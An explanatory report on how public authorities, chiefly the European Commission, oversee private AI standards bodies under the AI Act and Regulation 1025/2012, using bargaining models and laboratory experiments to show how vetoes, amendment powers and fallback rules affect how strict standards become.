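# Public oversight of private AI standards bodies and the risk of weak standards

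## Who writes AI standards and what powers public authorities hold over them

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out, in more detail than a statute usually can, how a developer should test, control and document an AI system. Private organisations called standards bodies write many of them. Their committees include companies, independent experts, civil society groups and government officials, who look for a text that no important interest still opposes. Governments then use these standards to supply the measurement, test or procedure for a goal that a law states in general terms.

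This division of labour spares legislators a job they rarely have the expertise to do. But if a standard needs the agreement of nearly every participant, the one who wants the least safety has a lot of influence over how strict it is, and the law may end up relying on a weak standard. Public authorities hold various powers to prevent this, from calling the first meeting to rewriting the final text. Whether those powers work, and how much they reduce speed and legitimacy, depends a good deal on procedural details.

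### Standards, committees and the reason companies comply

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standards work in the European Union, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous use. A technical specification sets requirements for a product, process, service or system, and may cover safety and quality levels, test methods, labelling or the procedure for checking compliance. The EU recognises three European standards bodies: CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

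Most of the work in such a committee happens in small working groups. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, nominate experts, many of them employed by companies, who draft the text clause by clause. Other members send in written comments, ideally with replacement wording, and the group goes through them until it reaches consensus. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, so a chair can proceed despite a single expert's objection. It is harder to proceed against the objection of a large industry or a national delegation, which can oppose the text again when it comes to a vote. It is often quicker to soften the clause, for example by changing "shall" to "should" or replacing a number with an adjective.

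Companies follow these formally voluntary standards mainly because of a legal benefit called the presumption of conformity. Once the EU has recognised a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its published answers on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system falls short. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants may choose to comply another way, but it must then make its own case that, for example, its human oversight is good enough, and a regulator may disagree years later.

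Manufacturers of some products have a further reason to apply recognised standards. Some product laws let manufacturers who do so check their own compliance. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software and the safety components of certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets such a manufacturer keep the self-check option for a product containing high-risk AI only if it has also applied recognised standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. Otherwise, an outside assessor is involved. The standards are legally voluntary, but that word is rather misleading about how companies behave. Most will aim for whatever level the standard sets, so if a standard leaves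 something out, the law in practice doesn't require it.

### What makes a standard weak

A weak standard requires less safety than the law or public purpose it serves. Suppose a standard for face recognition at border gates passes systems that wrongly match one traveller in fifty, when products already on sale make that mistake once in several thousand cases. The wording is clear and any laboratory can repeat the test, but the threshold is too low. A standard can also be weak because it is vague. A clause that requires providers of recruitment software to "take suitable measures against bias" names no groups, measurement or limit, so almost any conduct satisfies it. A standard may also require only paperwork. A company that must keep a written procedure for human oversight of its medical software can comply in full without anyone checking whether a tired radiologist notices when the software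 is wrong.

The European Commission has a checklist, agreed with the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, for catching some weaknesses in standards. The Commission described it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who looks into complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

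Those criteria work fairly well against vague clauses and requirements that only call for paperwork. They help less when a standard sets a threshold too low, because someone has to decide what the right threshold would have been, and the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission also intends to assess whether each standard offers a guaranteed level of protection, which requires a judgment about how much safety is enough and can't be done with a checklist.

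Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, which consists largely of procedures and records. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but found it unsuitable for Article 17 because the two texts differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. A standard that is sound for its original purpose can therefore be too weak to support a law it is later applied to.

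### The ladder of public powers

Public authorities' powers over private standards range roughly from light to heavy. At every level, much depends on what applies if no standard is approved. This fallback may be no rule at all, the law without technical detail, or a rule that the authority writes itself.

An authority's weakest power is to convene. It invites the parties, perhaps pays for a secretariat, and hopes they produce a standard. Companies that are content with no rule lose little by talking for years, so convening works better when a law is clearly coming. An authority can also commission a standard on specified subjects by a set date. The standards body may decline or run late, and the deadline matters only if missing it has consequences the drafters want to avoid. Officials may also attend meetings and comment on drafts without a vote. Their influence depends on whether the authority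 might reject the finished standard and how good a fallback it has if it does.

An authority with the power of ratification decides whether a private standard has legal effect. This power is decisive if the authority is in a position to refuse, but where a law is hard to apply without a standard and industry is pressing for one, officials may approve a text they think is poor because having none seems worse. The effect of a veto also depends on the fallback, meaning whatever applies without the standard, because it stays in force after a refusal. If the fallback is a demanding law with heavy fines and little guidance on how to comply, companies have good reason to return with a better text, but if there is no rule, a veto gives the most reluctant participant what it wanted. An authority may instead remand the standard, sending it back to the drafters with reasons. The drafters then know what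 would be approved, but they still have to agree on it, and the fallback applies until a text is approved.

Approval with restrictions lets the authority give legal effect to most of a standard while withholding it from particular clauses. The fallback then applies only to the matters those clauses would have covered. This makes partial refusal less disruptive than a full veto, provided that the approved clauses can work without the excluded ones.

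Amendment power lets the authority change the text itself. The fallback matters less here because officials can fix a flaw without waiting for the committee to agree. However, they need people who can write the missing clause, and the amended text is no longer one the drafters agreed to. The strongest power is to replace the private text with a public rule, which then serves as the fallback. Drafters will take that prospect seriously only to the extent that they believe the authority has the staff, time and political backing to complete the rule.

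### The European procedure, step by step

The EU combines powers from both ends of this range. Its procedure begins when the Commission uses its power under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012 to ask a European standards body to draft a standard. The Commission sets the deadline and the content requirements. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the request, and the standards body has a month to accept or refuse it. A European standard adopted in response to such a request, to support an EU law on products, is called a harmonised standard.

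For high-risk AI the Commission made a first request in 2023, before the AI Act was law. It replaced that request with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers ten subjects:

- risk management
- quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
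- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the checking of systems against the rules

The standards were due on 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the date of the decision, but were still in draft when the deadline passed. CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every three months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The standards must contain "an appropriate level of detail" and, "where applicable", test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. Because test methods are required only where applicable, a committee that cannot agree on a test for human oversight may conclude that none applies.

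Drafting then passes to JTC 21. When it replied to the Ombudsman, the Commission had seven officials registered there as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the application of the AI Act. They attend plenary and working group meetings and explain what the law requires, but they cannot vote and do not write the standards' text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the draft standards and sent comments. They mainly found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

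When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry in which any interested party may read it and comment. The drafters work through the comments, and the national standards bodies vote. Since a 2022 amendment, Article 10 has allowed only representatives of these national bodies to decide whether to accept a request, start new work for it and adopt the standard. A company whose employees wrote half the text therefore has no vote of its own on adoption, though it may influence how its national body votes.

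Under Article 10(5), the Commission and the standards bodies together check an adopted standard against the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, Article 10(6) obliges the Commission to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal without delay. This publication, known as citation, is the EU's form of ratification. The Commission should not cite a standard that falls short of the law, and as the article is worded, it also may not refuse to cite a satisfactory standard because it would have preferred a stricter one.

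A cited standard gives a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act, but only for the provisions the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to those provisions, and for anything else a company must work from the Act itself. Citation also changes a standard's legal standing. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, and the Commission accepts that it must monitor the standardisation work in detail before citing a standard.

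Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament may also object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults and decides. If the standard's reference has not yet been published, the Commission may publish it, publish it with restriction or refuse to publish it. If the reference has already been published, the Commission may maintain, restrict or withdraw it. It may also ask the standards body to revise the standard. Decisions about a published reference are harder to take because a sufficient majority of member states can block them in committee, whereas the committee's opinion on a first publication is only advisory. Article 11 does not give companies, consumer groups or individual citizens the right to object.

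### What the Commission may not write, and what it may write instead

The limits of these powers came up when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the openness of AI standards work. The Ombudsman asked how the European Commission could disclaim responsibility for the outcome after the *James Elliott* judgment. The Commission replied that it was responsible for requesting the standards, monitoring the work and making the final assessment, but said the technical content was the responsibility of the standards bodies. As long as the procedure is lawful and the text meets the legal requirements, the Commission considers itself "not empowered to interfere" with the drafters' technical decisions.

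In practice, the Commission can influence a standard's technical content without drafting it. When an official tells a working group that its accuracy clause lacks detail, the drafters know that the same office will later decide whether to cite the standard. This influence can be considerable, but if the committee will not write the clause, the Commission cannot add it to the standard itself.

The European Commission can write a common specification as an alternative to a harmonised standard. Article 3(28) of the AI Act defines a common specification as a set of technical specifications, in the sense of Regulation 1025/2012, that provides a means of complying with certain requirements of the Act. Under Article 41, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may adopt one only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the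 deadline, or delivered standards that do too little for fundamental rights or do not comply with the request. There must also be no cited standard for the requirements in question and none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum and submit its draft to a committee of member states.

A common specification carries the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It is stricter in one respect, because a company that departs from it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. It is also provisional, because the Commission must repeal it after citing a harmonised standard on the same requirements. A standards body can therefore replace a common specification by delivering a standard good enough to cite.

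The Commission can reject a standard and, under certain conditions, replace it, but it cannot correct the text itself. If a standard is mostly good but has flaws, the Commission must choose between accepting it with restrictions, rejecting it, and replacing it with common specifications, which requires a long procedure. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans at that stage for common specifications on AI and preferred to fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

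In its original form, the AI Act would have applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 even if no standards existed, leaving companies to work out how to comply from the law alone. The July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited the late arrival of the standards as one reason. Until those dates, these requirements do not apply to high-risk AI, whether or not the standards are ready. A committee member who preferred no rule could conclude that delaying standards can help delay the law, although delay in a new technical field also has many innocent causes.

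How readily the Commission should write specifications itself is disputed well beyond AI. The Commission has proposed the same tool for other product laws on similar conditions, according to a European Parliament summary. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, wants to limit the tool to well-defined exceptional cases and add safeguards for openness and participation, which implies that specifications written by a public authority can have legitimacy problems too.

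In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. It would set clearer deadlines and treat common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", and the Commission expects the average time for developing a standard to fall from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) notes that the new law would repeal the 2012 regulation and lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. Small-business groups were still pressing for stronger representation on 3 December 2026 (SBS, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). The 2012 procedure applies until Parliament and the member states adopt a new text.

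### Five arrangements compared

Other arrangements give public authorities different degrees of power. For general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, the EU uses a code of practice. Following the code gives no presumption of conformity, and under the July 2026 amendment the Commission publishes an assessment of such codes but does not formally approve them. In the United States, federal agencies review rules written by private bodies in electricity, securities trading and horse racing, and two of the three can also rewrite them.

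| Arrangement | Who drafts | Public powers over the text | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards for AI | CEN and CENELEC | Commission, observe, ratify, veto, restrict, replace; no amendment | No high-risk rule until the new dates, then the bare law or common specifications |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Independent experts whom the Commission convenes | Convene, assess, replace if inadequate; no formal ratification | The Act's general duties, or common rules from the Commission |
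| US electricity reliability | North American Electric Reliability Corporation | Commission, ratify, remand; no amendment | The earlier standard, or none |
| US securities | Stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, FINRA | Ratify, veto, amend | The existing rule, or one from the federal agency |
| US horse racing | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | Ratify, veto, amend | The existing rule, or one from the federal agency |

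## What bargaining models predict about veto and amendment powers

Economists and political scientists have long studied what happens when one group writes a proposal and another may only accept or refuse it. Their models specify what each party wants and what it gets if there is no agreement, then work out which agreements are possible. Many of these models concern school budgets, legislatures or stockbrokers, but a standards committee whose text needs public ratification is in much the same position. Because the models leave out a great deal, it is fairly easy to see which feature of a procedure leads to a strict or a weak standard.

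### A committee of four and a public authority

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for testing recruitment software. The standard's strictness can range from 0 (no requirement) to 10 (the most demanding tests anyone has suggested). Each party wants the standard as close as possible to its ideal level, so a party whose ideal is 4 likes 2 and 6 equally well. The committee has four members, who must all agree: a software vendor with an ideal of 2, an employers' association at 4, a testing laboratory at 6 and a consumer group at 8. A public authority, whose ideal is also 8, can veto the text but cannot change it.

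Each party accepts any text at least as close to its ideal as the fallback. If the fallback is no rule, strictness is 0, which is 2 points from the vendor's ideal of 2. The vendor therefore accepts nothing above 4, which is also 2 points away. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| Party | Ideal | Accepts if the fallback is no rule (0) | Accepts if the fallback is a public rule at 6 |
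|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Employers' association | 4 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 6 |
| Testing laboratory | 6 | 0 to 10 | 6 only |
| Consumer group | 8 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Public authority | 8 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| All of them | | 0 to 4 | 6 only |

If the fallback is no rule, the committee cannot agree on anything above 4. It will not settle below 2, because all four members prefer 2 to anything lower. The result lies between 2 and 4, depending on who drafts and how well they bargain. The authority wants 8, but even a text at 2 is closer to 8 than no rule is, so it ratifies whatever the committee sends and its veto does not change the result.

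The authority might announce that it will refuse anything below 4. If the vendor believed this, it would agree to 4, which is no worse for it than having no rule. But if the committee sends a text at 2 anyway and the authority refuses it, the authority is left with 0. An authority that expects to review dozens of standards may accept that loss to protect its reputation. Even then it cannot get more than 4, because the vendor would rather have no rule than a standard at 5.

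Now suppose that a public rule at 6 applies if the parties approve no standard. The vendor would accept anything up to 6, but the laboratory's ideal is 6, so it refuses any change, and the consumer group refuses anything lower. The only text that everyone accepts is 6. The standard is at least 2 points stricter than before, although nobody's preferences have changed and the authority has no new power over the text. The authority does not need its veto, because the laboratory and the consumer group would block a weaker text themselves.

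An authority with amendment power can set the standard at 8 under either fallback if its version takes effect without returning to the committee. If the members must approve the amended text, the vendor refuses 8 when the fallback is no rule, and the highest achievable standard is again 4. Remand has the same limit, because the committee still needs the vendor's agreement.

### Why a bad fallback helps whoever writes the proposal

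Romer and Rosenthal proved the general result behind these numbers in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They studied local votes on public spending, in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and voters approve or reject it by majority. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants the largest budget that will pass, knows what every voter wants, and faces one vote with no rival proposal.

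Suppose a voter's ideal budget is *v* and rejecting the proposal would leave a smaller budget, *q*. If the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally, the largest budget the voter will accept is 2*v* − *q*, which is as far above *v* as *q* is below it. The official proposes the most that the decisive voter will accept, so lowering *q* raises the proposal by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal showed, without assuming this symmetry, that voters approve a budget at least as large when the fallback is worse for them as when it is better.

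In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the size of the new bridge should not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one that passes, but the department never offers it.

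In the committee of four, whether a weak public rule does harm or good can therefore depend on who writes the proposal. Suppose the consumer group writes it and needs the vendor's agreement. For a fallback *q* of 2 or less, the strictest standard the vendor accepts is 4 − *q*, which is 4 when there is no public rule. A public rule at 1 lowers this limit to 3, because the vendor has less to gain from a deal, and a rule at 2 lowers it to 2. For public rules from 2 up to 8, the members cannot agree on any change, so the standard equals the public rule. The consumer group therefore needs a public rule stricter than 4 to do better than with no rule. If the vendor writes the proposal, the result without a public rule is 2, and any public rule above 2 is an improvement.

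The committee's drafters propose a standard, and the authority accepts or refuses it. Suppose the drafters act as a bloc with an ideal of 3, while the authority's ideal is still 8. The drafters would therefore choose 3 if nobody could refuse it.

| Fallback | Weakest text the authority accepts | Standard with a veto | What the veto adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
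| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The veto helps the authority most when the fallback is the rule the authority would choose, and not at all when the fallback is no stricter than what the drafters would have offered anyway. The last two rows are less obvious. A fallback of 10 might be a law so hard to apply without a standard that useful products leave the market. The authority dislikes this too, which lets the drafters offer only 6. A harsher fallback therefore strengthens the authority only while officials are willing to accept that fallback.

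Romer and Rosenthal warned of a similar effect when the US Congress was considering bills to review every federal programme from a budget of zero. Few legislators would let the courts or national defence go unfunded, so an agency running an essential programme could ask for more if the alternative was no funding. Drafters could gain the same advantage under a law that lets safety standards lapse unless the authority approves a replacement.

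### Deadlock and the value of waiting

In these examples the fallback applies at once and stays in force. But legislators may postpone the law if there is no standard, as the EU did for high-risk AI in July 2026. In the four-member committee, suppose the public rule at 6 is due to apply for the next five years, but the members expect legislators to postpone it for two years if there is no standard. No rule would apply during those two years.

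A standard at 6 is 4 points from the vendor's ideal in each of the five years, a total loss of 20. Deadlock means a loss of 2 points a year for two years and 4 points a year for three, a total of 16. The vendor therefore gains from blocking a standard at 6, even though it ends up under a rule at 6. The strictest standard it would now accept is 5.2, which also gives it a total loss of 16 over the five years.

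The prospect of postponement also weakens the parties that want a strict standard. In a deadlock, the authority loses 8 points a year for two years and 2 points a year for three, a total of 22, so it would ratify any standard of 3.6 or higher to avoid one. The laboratory and the consumer group have the same minimum. The parties can now agree on anything from 3.6 to 5.2, whereas before they could agree only on 6. If the members expect legislators to renew the postponement every time, the fallback is effectively no rule, and the highest standard the vendor will accept drops to 4.

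This calculation leaves out some reasons to settle early. A vendor may want to design its next product around a known test, or worry that a scandal will lead to a much harsher law. But a vendor that does prefer to wait can delay the standard by conceding a little more slowly on each clause, without sabotaging the work.

Delay can also arise when every member prefers any of the proposed standards to none. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) models firms that want compatible products but prefer different technologies. In a committee, they negotiate until one side gives way. In a market, each firm commits to a technology without negotiating and hopes the others follow, and coordination fails if firms commit to different technologies at the same time. The committee is slower because each firm has a reason to wait for the other to give way. But it is more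 likely to produce a common standard, and it does better than the market even after counting the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms can negotiate but also commit on their own, does better still.

Two firms can lose a lot by waiting for each other to give way. Suppose each gains 10 if its own proposal becomes the standard and 6 if its rival's does. If both know this and play the same strategy, each must be indifferent between holding out and giving way now, which is worth 6. Each can then expect only 6, because the losses from delay offset the extra gain from possibly winning. Tossing a coin on the first day would give each an average of 8.

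A coin may pick the worse proposal. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) therefore assumed that each firm privately knows the quality of its own proposal. A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins, though possibly after a long wait. The delay grows with vested interest, the extra share that a firm receives when its own proposal wins, and disappears if there is none. When firms do have a vested interest, it is often better to let a neutral party break the deadlock after a while, even one that knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. One example they give is a government agency that must choose by a fixed date but will accept an earlier industry consensus.

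A deadline of this kind works because something definite happens when it passes. Farrell and Simcoe note that if everyone is just left with nothing, the parties can start again unless they can commit to that outcome. Applying their result to safety raises another problem, because they assume that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard, whereas the vendor in the worked example prefers no rule to anything above 4. A member like that may hold out without having a better proposal to defend, and the party that can wait longest may be the one that wants the least safety.

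### What rewriting does to the drafters' expertise

The worked example, in which amendment power looks like the obvious remedy, assumes that the authority knows exactly what a text at 8 will achieve. Officials often do not know this about a real standard. For example, a clause requiring a bias test on recruitment software may catch most unfair systems or very few, and the companies' engineers can probably predict which better than officials can.

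*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) studies this problem in the US House of Representatives, which often agrees not to amend the bills its committees send it. In the model, a bill's real effect equals what its text specifies plus an unknown amount, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within a certain range. With effort, a committee can learn this amount. The full chamber sees whether the committee has done the work but not what it found. Under an open rule, the chamber may then amend the bill freely, while under a closed rule it must choose between the bill and the existing policy.

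If the chamber can rewrite the bill freely, it will use anything it learns from it to get the outcome it prefers. The committee wants a different outcome, so it has a reason to slant its proposal. In a standards committee, drafters who want a lenient test might exaggerate how demanding their draft already is, hoping that officials will leave it alone. Officials know this and discount what they hear, so they get only rough information. In the model, the chamber learns nothing from the bill once the gap between the two preferred outcomes reaches a quarter of the range of the unknown amount. The committee then has no reason to acquire expertise, because it would not influence the result.

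A closed rule gives the committee an outcome closer to its own ideal, in effect rewarding its work, and gives the chamber a policy whose consequences it understands better. Gilligan and Krehbiel found that this exchange benefits the chamber when the two sides want similar things. When they disagree somewhat more, it benefits the chamber only if the committee would not otherwise acquire the expertise. When they disagree more still, the chamber does better to keep its freedom to amend, even if it has to decide with poor information.

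Solving their equations puts the limits at about 16 and 20 per cent of the range of the unknown amount. Suppose that, as far as officials know, a clause's effect could fall anywhere in a range as wide as the whole 10-point scale. An authority with an ideal of 8 should then give up amendment power if the drafters' ideal is between about 6.4 and 8, and keep it if their ideal is below 6. The less uncertain officials are, the closer the drafters' ideal must be to 8 for giving up the power to make sense. Expertise is therefore a good reason not to rewrite the drafters' work if they broadly share the authority's aims, but a poor one if they want much less safety than the authority does.

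These limits depend on assumptions that may not hold for standards work. One is that the existing policy is what the chamber would choose without expert advice, which is a better fallback than no rule. Another is that the committee must send a bill under the open rule, but a private standards body can decline the work, and its experts may stop volunteering if officials keep rewriting what they produce. A third is that the chamber commits to a rule before the committee begins. The European Commission is committed because it lacks the power to amend, whereas an authority that has the power can only promise not to use it.

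A legislature can encourage expertise in other ways besides restricting amendments. After several sessions without an energy law in the 1970s, the House set up a special committee with extra staff and more moderate members, and also restricted amendments to its bill, which became law. A public authority could similarly pay for test laboratories or independent experts, which would make it easier for the authority to find out what a clause does and depend less on companies to explain it.

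### Threats that officials never carry out

An authority may have the most influence when it seems to do nothing. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled an organisation that polices brokers and serves their interests. It decides how often to investigate possible fraud and what penalties to impose. The brokers then compete by offering contracts to customers, who cannot see directly whether an investment has done well.

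A customer can keep a broker honest by threatening punishment or by offering a generous fee for reporting success. If investigations are rare, the threat is weak and the customer must offer a larger fee. Brokers as a group gain from these larger fees, so their organisation investigates less often than customers would like. By doing so, it can give its members market power without fixing prices.

The model then adds a government that cares about customers and can also investigate, but at a higher cost. The government moves after seeing what the private organisation has chosen. If the private organisation investigates as often as the government would have alone, the government has no reason to investigate further. The private organisation therefore raises its rate just enough to keep the government from investigating.

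*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) reports a laboratory test of the model, which bore out its predictions. In the baseline version, the private organisation can investigate 0, 32 or 67 per cent of cases. Without government oversight, its best choice is 32 per cent, which earns it 17 points. With oversight, that choice earns only 10 points because the government adds its own investigations. Choosing 0 earns 8 points, since the government then investigates 67 per cent of cases. The organisation's best choice is now to investigate 67 per cent itself, which earns it 11 points and keeps the government out. The threat of government investigation therefore more than doubles private enforcement, even though the government investigates no cases.

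Private enforcement does not always rise that far. In another version, where the investment is more likely to succeed, the private organisation does better by investigating 37 per cent of cases and letting the government add to that. But the main result shows how hard it is to judge an authority's power by how often the authority uses it. If officials could readily write a public rule at 6, a committee might deliver 6 every time and they would never write one. They would also never write one if they lacked the staff, and the committee knew it. An observer needs to know what the committee would have done without the threat, which official records rarely show.

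The strength of the threat also depends on how much enforcement the government would carry out. The government in the model weighs the cost of investigating against the benefit to customers, so a government with higher costs may enforce less, and the private organisation then has less to match. An authority with few engineers could get weaker standards for the same reason, even if nobody ever tests whether it would act. Private enforcement may also harm the public. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), by the same three economists, shows that it can crowd out the reputational penalties that dishonest brokers would otherwise suffer, leaving customers worse off.

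Governments can influence private overseers through payments as well as threats. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by the government. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely, and some do so only when a capable regulator is watching. In this evolutionary model, regulators and companies mostly copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new.

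In the main example, good methods catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies and cost a regulator 1 unit, while poor methods cost nothing and catch none. Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. When a regulator uses good methods, the companies that adapt behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A regulator with poor methods loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing in good methods, and the companies go back to taking risks.

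Bova and colleagues proposed paying every regulator 1.2 units and taking the money back if it missed unsafe conduct it should have found. When companies adapt to the regulator they face, a capable regulator earns 0.2 units and a poor one earns nothing, so regulators have a financial reason to use good methods. The scheme does not work against companies that are unsafe whatever the regulator does, because the capable regulator misses too many of them and loses money. Some unsafe conduct therefore continues.

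Bova and colleagues also compared this market with direct government regulation, assuming that the government detects unsafe conduct equally well. Government regulation deterred more of the conduct that society would want to prevent, but it slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. They concluded that the private market handles uncertainty about risk better, though slowing companies down matters less when AI failures would do great harm to outsiders. Their scheme needs a government that can independently discover what private regulators miss. A standards authority similarly needs to be able to recognise weak standards in order to refuse them.

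### Relaxing the assumptions

The worked example puts strictness on one scale, but a real standard has many clauses, and members can trade concessions between them. Suppose the vendor's ideal is 2 on both accuracy testing and record keeping, but it cares three times as much about record keeping. With no rule on either, its loss is 2 for accuracy plus 6 for records, or 8. If the other members offer it 2 on records, it will accept accuracy tests as strict as 10, which also give it a loss of 8. If members negotiated each clause separately, the vendor would reject anything above 4 on either one. Bargaining over several clauses together can therefore produce a standard that is strict in some places and weak in others.

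Farrell and Simcoe point out that such trades can fail when one side must deliver later. A trade within a single document is safer because all the clauses take effect together, but an authority can undo it by approving only part of the standard. If the authority rejects the lenient record-keeping clause and keeps the strict accuracy tests, the vendor loses what it received in return for its agreement and will be more cautious next time. Selective approval can therefore improve the current standard but make the next one harder to negotiate.

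Romer and Rosenthal's proposer also knows exactly what the voters will accept. Committee members have good reasons to hide this. If the vendor convinces the others that its ideal is 1 instead of 2, they will think it accepts nothing above 2, when its true limit is 4. They may settle for a weaker text than they needed to, or they may suspect a bluff, ask for 5 and get nothing. The authority's limits may be unclear too. In the simple models, a veto never occurs because the drafters know what the authority will refuse and do not propose it. An actual veto suggests that someone misjudged the other side or wanted to influence future negotiations.

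Treating consensus as unanimity may overstate the vendor's power, since a chair can sometimes proceed over one company's objection. If the committee can overrule the vendor and the fallback is no rule, the other three members can agree on anything between 4 and 8. The weakest possible result is then 4, which was the strictest possible when the vendor had a veto.

The committee may also overrule the members who want more safety. Suppose the laboratory and the consumer group have too little influence to block a text, and the fallback is the public rule at 6. The vendor and the employers' association would then choose something between 2 and 4. The authority's veto matters a great deal here because it keeps the standard at 6. A veto backed by a strict fallback can therefore prevent a weak standard when the members who want more safety are absent or outvoted. If the fallback is no rule, the authority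 would still accept the weak text.

These predictions assume that the authority wants a strict standard. Officials may worry more about domestic companies or the cost to small firms, and European authorities have at times wanted a laxer rule than private drafters did. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an evolutionary model of users, AI developers and regulators, allows for regulators that pursue their own interests, and finds that their incentives matter. Suppose the authority's ideal is 3 and the public rule at 6 is already in place. With a veto alone, the authority cannot weaken the standard, because refusing a text at 6 leaves the rule at 6. With amendment power, it can set the standard at 3. If there is no public rule, even a veto can weaken the standard. A committee that has overruled the vendor might agree on 8, but this authority would reject anything above 6.

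## Laboratory committees and measured delay in real standards bodies

Bargaining models assume that people work out what they can get and accept any offer that beats waiting. Researchers have tested this by paying students to bargain over small sums, mostly in a game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen member of a small committee proposes how to divide a pot of money. If enough members vote for the proposal, the pot is divided as proposed and the game ends. Otherwise the pot shrinks and the committee tries again, with a new random draw for proposer.

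The shrinking pot represents the losses from delay. In most versions of the game, the theory predicts no delay, because the first proposer offers just enough to win the votes needed. Unlike the software vendor that preferred no rule to a strict one, everyone in this game loses money if there is no agreement.

### Committees whose members can amend a proposal

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, compared committees that could amend a proposal with committees that could only accept or reject it. They recruited 40 students from two universities into eight committees of five. Each committee divided up to 15 pots of $25, one after another, by majority vote, and a pot shrank by 20 per cent whenever a proposal failed. Four committees voted on each proposal as it stood. In the other four, a randomly chosen second member could either call the vote or propose a rival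 division. If the member proposed a rival, the committee chose between the two, and the winner went into the next round with a smaller pot.

Without amendments, the committees accepted 53 of 55 opening proposals. With amendments, they accepted 41 of 55, more than the half that the theory had predicted. The right to amend also made proposals more equal. Over the last five pots, proposers asked for about $9 to $10 for themselves without amendments, and roughly two-thirds of proposals left the two worst-off members with $2 or less between them. With amendments, proposers asked for $6 to $7, and only 4 per cent of proposals left two members with so little.

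Proposers seem to have shared more because they expected anyone they left out to offer a rival division. The loss from failed proposals was fairly small. Over the last five pots, 2 of 15 opening proposals failed under the amendment rule, for an average loss of at least 67 cents per pot. The two lowest offers together were $3.77 higher than without amendments. But there were only four committees under each rule, and each kept the same five students throughout, so there were few independent trials.

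The students also demanded more than the theory predicts. In a follow-up experiment, one player followed a computer's instructions and three times made an offer at or near the minimum that others should accept in theory. Each time, the members who were predicted to accept voted against it. A standard set exactly at a vendor's limit might fail in the same way, because people may refuse a deal that leaves them only slightly better off than no deal.

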